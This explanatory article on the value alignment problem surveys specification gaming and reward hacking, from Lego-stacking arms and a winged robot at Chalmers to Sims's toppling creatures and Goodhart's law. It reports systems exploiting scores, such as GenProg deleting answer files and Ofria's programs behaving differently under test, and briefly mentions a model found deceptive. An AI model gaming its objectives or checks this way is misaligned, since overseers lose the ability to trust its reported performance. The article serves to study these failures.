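# The value alignment problem: misspecified objectives, from flying robots to self-driving cars

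## What is the value alignment problem?

The value alignment problem is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what people want, or what they ought to want. It arises because the system's designers have to turn that goal into something a computer can calculate with, usually a number to maximize or minimize. If the number is a poor measure of the goal, a system that is better at optimizing it will do the wrong thing more effectively.

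Researchers call that number the objective. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) uses the term "standard model" for how AI has worked since the mid-twentieth century, with people defining the objective and the machine working out how to achieve it. A route planner, for instance, gets a destination and a penalty for each stretch of road, and looks for the route with the lowest total. Statisticians minimise a loss function and economists maximise utility or welfare, and they too mostly take the objective as given. Even a chatbot that accepts requests in plain English gets much of its behaviour from training against a score.

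### Two ways of using an objective

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method loosely modeled on natural selection. Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to walk, and describes each possible gait as a list of forty numbers that set when and how far each joint bends. The computer starts with a hundred random lists, runs the robot on each for ten seconds, and records how far the robot moves. The objective in this kind of search is called the fitness function, and here it is the distance moved. The computer then discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and runs the test again on the new hundred.

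Most of the changes make the gait worse, and the computer drops the lists containing them in the next round. A few changes help, and copies of those lists spread. After some hundreds of rounds, the best list may move the robot across the room in a way no engineer would have designed. The great attraction of the method is that nobody has to explain to the computer how legs work. But the computer hasn't been told what walking is either, so if a robot covers more ground by toppling forward and scrabbling, the computer keeps the lists that make it topple.

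Reinforcement learning gets its results by trial and error within the experience of a single agent, meaning a program that perceives and acts. The agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It acts, the situation changes, and it receives a reward, a number that comes from the reward function. Training then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The target is the total over time, and later rewards usually count for a little less than early ones. If r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second and so on, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

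r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

A reward function can be very short. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gives the example of backgammon, where the reward is zero until the game ends and then a single number between −192 and +192, depending on who won, by how much, and at what stakes. A program learns everything about the game from which habits lead to better final numbers. Russell also distinguishes the reward of a moment from how desirable it is to be in that moment. Two people smelling a rose may receive the same small reward, but their prospects differ a good deal if one is about to get married and the other is about to start a long prison sentence.

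Backgammon is an easy case because the score is what the players care about. Most things that people want from a machine have no official score, so designers have to make one up, and neither kind of training includes a step that compares the made-up score with what the designers wanted.

### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they really want. For example, schools can't observe a pupil's knowledge directly, so they treat exam marks as a measure of it, which is often good enough.

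An objective is misspecified when the behaviour that scores best on it is not the behaviour its designer wanted. Social media feeds may be a familiar example. The software that chooses what to show is typically designed to maximise clicks, as a proxy for showing people what they like. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points out that the software can get more clicks either by fitting its recommendations to the reader or by gradually changing the reader into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. The score does not distinguish between the two. Russell thinks the effect may be adding to political polarisation. He infers this from the objective and gives no measurements of readers, so his argument is better evidence that the objective is wrong than of how much harm it has done.

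Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is the resulting behaviour, in which a system scores well on the objective as stated without achieving the objective's purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework. The teacher rewards the right answers even though the student has learned nothing.

Krakovna and her colleagues, who were then at the AI company DeepMind, had collected about 60 cases from machines. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face at moments when the arm was not touching the block. The bottom face is high when the red block sits on the blue one, but also when the red block lies upside down. The trained arm flipped the red block over, which is much easier than picking it up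 and placing it. To prevent this, the researchers would have had to add that the block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to leave out because a person who heard the request would not need to be told them.

Krakovna and colleagues note that a researcher testing a learning algorithm can be pleased with the flipped block, because the algorithm found an unexpected way to a high score. For someone who wanted a stack of blocks, the same result is a failure. On their account, the designers specified the task badly, and the learning algorithm worked as it should.

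Skalse, Howe and colleagues define the idea mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two reward functions, the proxy that the machine trains on and the true one that expresses what people want. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected total of proxy reward while lowering the expected total of true reward, and unhackable otherwise. The Lego reward is hackable because a policy that flips the red block every time can earn more proxy reward than a clumsy one that sometimes manages to stack the blocks.

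### Wiener's warning

The worry is much older than these experiments. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on where automation was heading, and the journal *Science* published an adapted version the following May.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took much of his evidence from programs that played checkers. Such a program gave numerical weights to things like captured pieces and mobility. It periodically stopped playing and calculated from its past games which weights would have best fitted the ones it won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the common saying that a machine can only put out what somebody put in was false and dangerous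 to rely on. A learning machine could arrive at strategies its makers had not foreseen, faster than they could follow.

He then asked what happens when such a machine has the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also considered a machine meant to conduct a nuclear war, which would have to learn from war games because it could not learn from experience. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive.

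Wiener's warning comes near the end of the article. If people use a machine they cannot effectively stop once they have started it, he wrote, they had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

Russell and others usually quote this sentence without its middle, where Wiener explains why people might be unable to stop the machine. The action may be so fast and irrevocable that they don't have the information to step in before it is over. The factory owner had an off switch all along but didn't learn about the bottles in time. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but no longer send signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand up. He also gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react. His warning is therefore about both a wrong purpose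 and a correction that comes too late. A wrong purpose does far less damage where people can see the result in time and change it.

### King Midas

Wiener illustrated his point with stories about magic that grants wishes literally. One was W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Russell prefers the older story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. His wish was granted, and his food and drink turned to gold too.

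Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, uses the story of King Midas to describe a machine whose objective includes only some of the things people care about: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The comparison is useful mainly because the story involves no rebellious servant or broken machinery. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell calls the spontaneously evil machine of films "vanishingly unlikely" and says the more likely problem is a failure of value alignment, in which people give a machine objectives that do not quite match their own, perhaps without noticing. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, imagines the owner of a future household robot who asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner, forgets that there is no meat in the house, and comes home to find that the robot has cooked the cat.

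*AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, presents the Midas myth as a story about language as well as greed, because Midas could not list in advance every exception to his wish, and neither can a person who hands a task to an AI agent today. A less greedy king would have had the same difficulty with a more modest wish. Russell told Conn that a well-designed robot would have asked Midas whether he meant to include his food and his relatives, and would have suggested a magic word to use on the objects he wanted turned to gold.

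In Ovid's version of the myth, the god lets Midas wash the gift away in a river, so the king gets the correction that Wiener feared would come too late. Russell makes the same point about genies in *If We Succeed*, where the third wish is always to undo the first two. A machine that acts quickly in the real world may not give anyone the chance to undo a mistake.

Russell still tells the story, but he now regrets the term "alignment", which he first used in 2014, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an interview he gave that autumn. People take the term to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers out of reach. He gave the interview shortly after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release. Tests had shown the model to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The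 Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

### The technical half and the normative half

So far the aim has been easy to state: a stack of blocks, a factory that stays solvent, a dinner that spares the cat. The philosopher Iason Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical half and a normative half, and these cases all belong to the technical half. The technical problem is how to make a machine reliably act on a chosen aim. That includes writing an objective without loopholes and making sure that the trained system keeps to the aim in situations it didn't encounter in training. The normative problem is which aim to choose. ("Normative" here means concerning what ought to be the case.) Should the machine do what its user says, what the user means, or what would be good for the user, and how should it take everyone else into account?

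Progress on the technical half does not answer the normative question, because a perfect method for loading aims into machines would work equally well for bad aims. The normative half also does not need to produce a single code of ethics for every machine. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell responds to the suspicion that it does by saying that nobody he knows in the field believes in one universal set of human values to install.

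Gabriel also argues that the two halves affect each other. Reinforcement learning trains a system to get the largest total reward, so it fits well with moral theories that judge actions by a total, such as the utilitarian view that one should produce the most happiness overall. It is less obvious how to train the same kind of system to respect a right, if a right is something that one may not override just to get a higher total. An engineer who picks a training method may therefore make some moral views easier to build in than others without meaning to.

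Not every tool raises the normative question in this form. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of counting a device's degrees of freedom. A hammer has none because it cannot respond to its surroundings. A switch that some change in the environment can flip has one, and a large network of switches has a great many. The more a system's behaviour can vary with circumstances, the more it can favour one value over another, and the more somebody has to decide what it should favour.

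A flying robot illustrates almost only the technical half of the problem. If engineers score it on height or lift and it scores well without flying, nobody disagrees about what it should have done. A self-driving car involves both halves. Its engineers have to turn "drive well" into quantities a computer can work with, and they can get those wrong, as the Lego researchers did. They also have to decide how much delay to passengers is worth a slightly smaller risk to a cyclist, and the passengers and the cyclist may disagree. This trade-off comes up on ordinary commutes, not just in the emergencies that Gabriel and Ghazavi mention, which many writers discuss using the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about whether one may cause one death to prevent several.

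## What happened when winged robots were scored on height or lift?

Three researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, built a winged robot and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for ways to move its wings. Their paper, *Creation of a Learning, Flying Robot by Means of Evolution* (Augustsson, Wolff and Nordin, 2002), won the best-paper award in evolutionary robotics at a conference on evolutionary computation in New York. Writers on AI sometimes use the robot as an example of a machine that raises its score in the wrong way. It did so for a while, but the experiment ended better than the example suggests.

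### The Chalmers robot

*Winged robot learns to fly* (Sample, 2002), an article in *New Scientist*, describes the machine as having metre-long balsa wood wings covered with a light plastic film. Small motors could move the wings forwards, backwards, up or down, and twist them either way. The robot could slide up and down two vertical rods, and it hung from an elastic band at the start of each test. A movement detector measured how much lift the robot produced.

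A computer program sent the robot 20 instructions a second, which were random at first. Each instruction told the robot either to do nothing or to move its wings slightly in some direction. The program evolved sequences of these instructions, and a sequence's fitness was the lift that the detector registered. It paired the most successful sequences, swapped instructions at random between the two to make offspring, and tried the offspring on the robot. It had no description of flapping to work from. The run that Sample reports took about three hours, enough time for at most 216,000 small movements.

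The robot began by twitching and jerking. Then some sequences gained height, and one early method was to stand on the wing tips. A news story from the same week, which I. M. Esperto (2002) reposted on a pilots' forum under the title *I believe I can fly*, adds that the robot later climbed onto objects that people had accidentally left nearby. Both accounts call this cheating, although the program had no rule against it. The detector evidently responded when the body went up, and nothing on the test bench recorded whether the body was held up by lift or by a solid support.

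By the end of the three hours, the robot was flapping its wings. It turned them through 90 degrees, raised them, twisted them back to the horizontal and pushed down. This stroke makes sense because the wings meet little air when they rise edge-first and push against a lot of it when they come down flat.

The robot still could not fly. According to the news story, it was too heavy for its motor, and Peter Bentley, who worked on evolutionary computing at University College London, told Sample that the motors would never be strong enough. The story also says that the robot succeeded in "getting off the ground", but this refers to its rising along its rods.

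Neither account mentions anyone rewriting the score to remove the shortcuts. They disappeared because flapping scored better. The Chalmers score worked reasonably well in the end, since the best behaviour the program found was the one the researchers had hoped for. Standing on the wing tips was an intermediate stage, but it might easily have been the final one. This would have happened if the researchers had stopped the run early, or if standing had lifted the robot higher than flapping with its weak motors could.

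The accounts from 2002 describe a machine made of balsa wood, and a later paper on simulated flight cites the work as "online learning by a real robot". Because the robot was physical, its shortcuts cannot have come from an error in simulated physics. Some retellings describe a simulated bird instead, probably because they combine the Chalmers robot with the simulated creatures described below.

In experiments with a second physical machine, the researchers deliberately left lift out of the score. *Toward Evolved Flight* (Hunt, Hornby and Lohn, 2005) describes tests at NASA's Ames Research Center on a shop-bought ornithopter, a model aircraft that flies by flapping its wings. It had a wingspan of about four feet and weighed a little under a pound. The researchers hung it from a counterbalanced arm that swung round a central pivot, so that bad settings could not make it crash. The algorithm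 set the motor speed and the position of the tail, and each combination got a 15-second trial. In the first runs, fitness was forward speed alone.

The machine reached about 20 feet per second in the early runs and about 17 in the last ones, after its gears and hinges had worn loose. According to the table of its characteristics, it needed 22 feet per second to stay up on its own. Under the top-scoring settings, it was therefore moving too slowly to fly, partly because it was dragging the arm round. This misled nobody, as Hunt and colleagues had planned a later stage in which a setting would count only if the machine could have flown without the arm. An incomplete score does little harm when the people using it know what it leaves out and do not take a high score as proof of flight.

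### Fliers that preferred to glide

*Evolving Physically Simulated Flying Creatures for Efficient Cruising* (Shim and Kim, 2006) describes winged creatures that existed only in simulation. Their wings were jointed rods with triangles of film stretched between them, like a bat's wings. The algorithm could change the number, length and angle of the rods, and the rhythm in which each joint moved. The simulator released each creature in mid-air, already moving forward, and tracked it for 40 to 50 seconds.

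The score was much more elaborate than the one at Chalmers. One part rewarded time in the air. The other part added up four things at every moment of the flight:

1.2 × (forward speed ÷ ideal speed, up to a maximum of 1)
+ 1.2 ÷ (1 + vertical acceleration)
+ 1.2 ÷ (1 + angular acceleration)
+ 1.0 ÷ (1 + motor effort per kilogram)

The ideal speed is the one at which a creature of that size and shape needs the least power to stay up. Each of the last three terms is largest when its denominator is zero, so the score favours a creature that flies level, doesn't wobble and uses little effort. Downward acceleration counted double. The speed term was capped as a precaution, because the simulator put no explicit limit on the strength of the motors and a creature could otherwise have kept raising its score by beating its wings absurdly fast.

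Even so, when Shim and Kim gave a lot of weight to time in the air, stable gliders that did not move their joints took over. A glider eventually loses height and speed, but so slowly that the difference from a real flier showed up only in long trials. The other terms also favored gliding, because the scores for level flight, steadiness and low effort all fell at first when creatures began to flap. Giving less weight to time in the air did not solve the problem, because many creatures scored well for a moment and then crashed.

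Shim and Kim solved this by keeping the same score but requiring every creature to have at least one joint that moved back and forth. After that, most of the evolved creatures flapped well, and some folded their wings on the upstroke as birds do. The heaviest, at 15 to 18 kilograms, beat their wings about once a second, and the smallest, at under 50 grams, beat theirs between two and seven times a second. But the requirement meant that the designers had supplied part of the answer, because the search no longer had to find wing movement.

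### Creatures that grew tall

Most of the other well-known cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects first-hand accounts from researchers who had mostly shared these stories by word of mouth. In one of the oldest, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. The algorithm could change both the body and the network.

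Sims wanted creatures that could move over land, so he scored each one on its average ground speed over its ten simulated seconds of life. He hoped they would develop limbs or wriggle like snakes. Instead, they became tall and stiff and fell over. Some turned the fall into a somersault, which carried them a little further.

A rough calculation shows why taller creatures scored higher. When a rigid, uniform tower topples without its foot slipping, its centre moves sideways by half the tower's height. The centre of a ten-metre tower moves five metres, which averages half a metre per second over the ten seconds, and a twenty-metre tower averages twice that. Extra height also takes only a small change to the body plan, while a working leg needs many changes to both body and network before it gets the creature anywhere. The fix was to give each creature time to settle at the start of the simulation,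 so that a tower had already fallen when measurement began. Sims's creatures did go on to walk, swim and jump, and they are still among the best-known results in the field.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually worked, producing creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, because a tower's centre of gravity is already high.

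Krcah's fix was to score the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start, which was sensible because a standing tower's lowest block stays on the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their jumping scores were nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of its pole off the ground and fell head first, and as it turned over, the foot swung high into the air. This raised the block that had been lowest, so the creature scored well without jumping.

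Gaining height without flying, moving fast without walking and raising a foot without jumping all have the same explanation. In each case, the score measured one effect of the wanted behaviour, and an easier behaviour produced the same effect.

### Bad scores and buggy simulators

Sims also tried to evolve jumping, but his simulator's collision code had a bug. When creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw them into the air "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers", as Lehman and colleagues put it.

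Like Krcah's towers, these creatures scored well without jumping properly, but the fault is different. One way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether the behaviour would earn the same score in the real world. A real tower would cover ground if someone pushed it over, so its score is accurate but leaves out how the creature is supposed to move. A real creature that knocked its elbows together would stay where it was, so the simulator gave it a false score by calculating a height that no real body would have reached. The wing-tip stance at Chalmers has the same fault as the towers, since a real robot did it.

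Simulator bugs take many forms. Sims's program calculated motion in small time steps and treated forces as constant within each one. The resulting error was small for ordinary movements but accumulated for very fast ones. His swimming creatures exploited this by twitching small body parts, which gave them energy from nowhere and shot them through the water. In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by using longer steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures shrank to a few cells, and the steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected it. The force that pushed the cells out again sent the creatures drifting along the surface. Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would bring aircraft to a gentle stop on a carrier, and got nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The controllers were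 applying a force too large for the computer to store, which the program sometimes recorded as zero.

The two faults need different remedies. Somebody can usually look up the right answer to fix a bug, because physics determines how hard the ground pushes back, but no textbook gives the right score for "jumping". Testing on real hardware also helps only with bugs. Wahde (2007), in *Evolutionary robotics*, a chapter from a course at Chalmers, recommends checking every evolved controller in a physical robot. He mentions work in which simulated robots used unrealistically high levels of random noise to get good results that physical robots could not reproduce. Such a check would expose the elbow-knockers immediately, but a tower would pass it.

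Physical tests have loopholes even without software bugs, because the setup can include things nobody meant to be part of the test, such as the objects left near the Chalmers robot. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Adrian Thompson, who evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two electrical signals apart. The finished circuit worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature and only on that chip, whose manufacturing quirks it relied on. Its performance got worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit.

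### Repairing the score

A designer who catches one of these exploits will naturally add a rule against it. An invented example shows how that can go.

Suppose an evolutionary algorithm scores light winged robots on their average body height over ten seconds, measured from where the body rests on the floor at the start. A robot that flaps weakly and hovers just off the floor scores 2 centimetres, while one that stands on its wing tips scores 15. The algorithm copies the robots that stand and discards those that flap, including any whose descendants might eventually have flown properly.

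The designer puts a contact switch on each wing tip and counts height only while both tips are off the floor, so standing on the tips scores nothing. But the wings have a joint halfway along, and a robot can bend them and prop itself on the joints with its tips in the air, which scores 11 centimetres. The designer then counts height only while no part of the robot touches the floor, and the robots hop instead. A hop that peaks at 10 centimetres has an average height of just under 7 while the robot is in the air, so a robot that spends half the trial in the air scores about 3.3.

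| Behaviour (invented figures, in centimetres) | Average height | Counted only with wing tips off the floor | Counted only with nothing touching the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeble flapping | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Standing on the wing tips | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Propped on the wing joints | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Hopping | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Flapping does not get the top score in any column. Both patches ruled out a posture the designer had already seen, but neither measured whether air was holding the robot up, which is what the designer cared about. A better fix might be to hang the robot from a force gauge, too high to stand on the floor or hop from it, and score the average upward force from the wings over the whole trial. The robot could still briefly raise the reading by jerking its body up and down, but the jerks would average out over a long enough trial. This score would have gaps too, since a robot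 can produce plenty of lift and still be far too unstable to fly. But even feeble flapping would score higher than staying still, and the score would rise as the flapping got stronger.

Some attempts to repair a flawed score have worked and others have failed. The physicists who worked with William Punch wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and scored each arrangement with a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next high-scoring results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

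Charles Ofria wanted to study how small self-copying programs evolved to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then started to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

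Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose. Some programs now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, at random. A program that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow during the test and could still speed up afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by following each line of descent and deleting any program, as it ran, that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors, instead of using a separate test to predict how it would behave.

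GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, had similar problems. It scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. In one experiment, it turned a faulty sorting program into one that always returned an empty list. The tests accepted this because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which every candidate got a perfect score. When the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs in all these cases by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

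So researchers in a laboratory can often repair a score after each exploit. This works only if someone notices the exploit, failed attempts use up little more than computer time, and the experiment can be run again. Krcah could watch a video of his creatures, and no one was hurt when Feldt's simulated aircraft stopped too hard.

### What the anecdotes can show

All these stories were published because they surprised somebody. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The collection is good evidence that such failures happen, even to competent people, but it can't show how often, because nobody counted the experiments in which the first scoring rule worked as intended.

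A crude score can still produce the intended behaviour. Wahde describes a simulated robot that had to clear rubbish from the middle of an arena. Its score was the average squared distance of the objects from the centre at the end of the trial, about as crude a measure as Krcah's. Early robots ran in circles and bumped into objects by luck. Later ones pushed objects to the wall, zigzagging to keep them in front, then swept back to look for more. The best put nearly everything by a wall, and the controller worked almost as well in a real robot. Nobody would submit this result to a collection of surprises, because the robot did what it was meant to do. Krcah's first score, too, usually produced the intended jumpers, though it sometimes produced towers.

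People still cite the falling towers. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment We Came up with by Looking* (2026) begins with them and quotes DeepMind researchers, who keep a list of such cases, as writing that "these behaviours are common." The researchers may well be right, but even a long list of cases cannot establish that.

Retelling also changes the details. AI Weirdness, a popular blog, wrote that Krcah's first score was the height of the tallest block, while the 2018 collection gives it as the height of the centre of gravity. The difference is harmless, since a tower scores well on either measure. AI researchers have also long told a story about a neural network that was trained to recognise tanks in photographs but learned to recognise the time of day instead. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of the story's origins, concludes that this probably never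 happened. The cases in the 2018 collection are more reliable because the people who ran the experiments supplied them, though sometimes long after the event.

Some of the surprises were welcome. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they used a simulator to build a large collection of gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. As with the flipped Lego block, whether this counts as a success depends on what the designer wanted. The trick is physically similar to standing on wing tips, but the researchers were looking for ways to move on broken legs, and a gait that needs no feet is one. Lehman and colleagues class it as a legitimate solution.

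The collection may also be missing cases, because a case can enter it only if somebody noticed it, and the problems were hard to spot from the scores alone. Krcah's second experiment looked like a nearly tenfold improvement until he watched the creatures. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues were inferring the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. They were delighted with their very high scores until an expert looked at the layouts and said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could take them for a solution. Where the exploit was less obvious, or where nobody looked, the result may have been published as a success.

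## Why does optimising a slightly wrong objective defeat its purpose?

A machine with a nearly right objective often does a nearly right job, but the result can be much worse. Russell gave a general reason for this in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may dislike the outcome very much.

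### Leaving out one of two variables

Suppose a scheduling program divides a tutor's ten-hour working day into *a* hours of teaching and *b* hours of preparation. Pupils gain more from longer teaching time and from better lessons, and lesson quality depends on preparation, so let the day's true value be *a* × *b*. The program scores the day by *a* alone, because teaching hours are easy to count.

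| Hours taught, a (the score) | Hours prepared, b | True value, a × b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The program starts with two hours of teaching and adds more. At first this helps, because the tutor has more preparation time than two hours of lessons can use. The third hour of teaching raises the value from 16 to 21. The sixth lowers it slightly, from 25 to 24, and the tenth reduces it to zero. Each added hour raises the score by one point, so the program does not stop at five hours, where the value is highest.

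Early results are therefore a poor guide to how well a proxy works. The pupils gain from each of the program's first three changes, so someone who checked only those might reasonably decide that teaching hours were a good proxy. By the time the score has risen from 2 to 8, the pupils are back where they started. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of language models. Early on, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but further training leads to unfamiliar outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

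Preparation falls to zero because it uses hours that could go to teaching, even though the score doesn't penalise it. This is why the word "often" matters in Russell's sentence. When an unscored variable doesn't compete with a scored one, optimising the score gives no particular reason to change it, so the program will leave the colour of the classroom walls alone.

Capping the score may not solve the problem. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk at Google, uses the example of programming the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The score leaves out a great deal, including a penalty for flooding the workshop and a far larger one for killing somebody. Extra water can never earn the broom more than 1, but the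 broom maximises its expected score and can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, another bucket might still raise the probability a little, in case there is a leak, and spilling water doesn't lower its score.

### Goodhart's law

Economists have their own version of the problem. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is broader: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the different failures that now go by this name.

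The mildest form of this failure is called regressional. Suppose a measure M equals the goal G plus some random error. Choosing the candidate with the highest M favours a high G, but it also favours a large positive error. If G and the error are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, then a candidate's G is on average only half its M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates probably have an advantage, but they are unlikely to be the best players. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, but a selector who knows about it can discount the scores, and the top scorer still has the highest expected G.

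In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, or how often very large gaps occur. If enormous errors are not very rare, a hard enough search for high scores may mostly find cases where the measure is badly wrong.

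In the extremal kind, the measure works in the range where people studied it and fails outside. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Someone who used ordinary days to work out how the readings relate to storm damage would be badly wrong about a hurricane. The tutor's timetable has the same problem. More teaching is always better between two and five hours, so a designer who had only seen days in that range would have no evidence of the peak.

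A causal failure occurs when an action improves the measure without advancing the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching the pupils anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models, whose developers often train a second model to score the first one's answers. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so the scoring model may learn to reward length. Training the language model to score well then produces longer answers that are no more informative. The Chalmers robot on its wing tips is another example, because it raised the detector's reading without producing lift.

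The fourth kind, adversarial, needs a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws* did not expect to see this kind in its 2022 experiments, because its models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately. It warned that its results might stop holding for models that could do so.

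These failures often occur together, and the list is more useful for diagnosis than for prediction. A designer can't use it to work out whether a particular incomplete score will lead to mild disappointment or to ruin. Two groups of researchers have tried to answer that sort of question with proofs.

### When an omission is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose score counts only some of them. The person always prefers more of every attribute. The world has limited resources, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot gradually changes the world to raise its score, which either reaches a maximum or grows without limit.

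Their first theorem makes Russell's remark precise. If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If an unscored attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

One example is a feed that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The score that the feed optimises includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being.

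As an invented example, suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and the utility is 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, the system stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and utility at about 14.1.

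That is worse than the start, but hardly a catastrophe. In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any level of utility, however low, a robot that fully optimises the score will end up below that level if even one unscored attribute has a low enough floor. This holds whichever attributes the designer chose to score and whatever search method the robot uses.

The theorem assumes that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for instance, when the benefits and costs of different attributes simply add together, each further unit of an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses, and those resources never become negligible. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could push at least one incomplete score to the limit while utility kept returning to a decent level.

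Several of these assumptions can fail. Floors are often higher than the theorem needs. If a rule guaranteed the tutor three hours of preparation, the scheduling program would stop at seven hours of teaching, worth 21, and the pupils would be better off than when it started. Some good things also help each other instead of competing, as when a well-rested tutor both teaches and prepares better. And in real projects, people rarely push a score to its limit, because they run out of money or somebody steps in.

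Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax two assumptions. In one version, the robot has to leave every unscored attribute as it found it. Any rise in a suitable score is then a real improvement, but the robot may have little room to improve anything. The scheduling program would have to keep preparation at eight hours of a ten-hour day, so it could not add any teaching time. The robot would also have to know what to leave alone, which is hard when the designer couldn't list everything that mattered in the first place.

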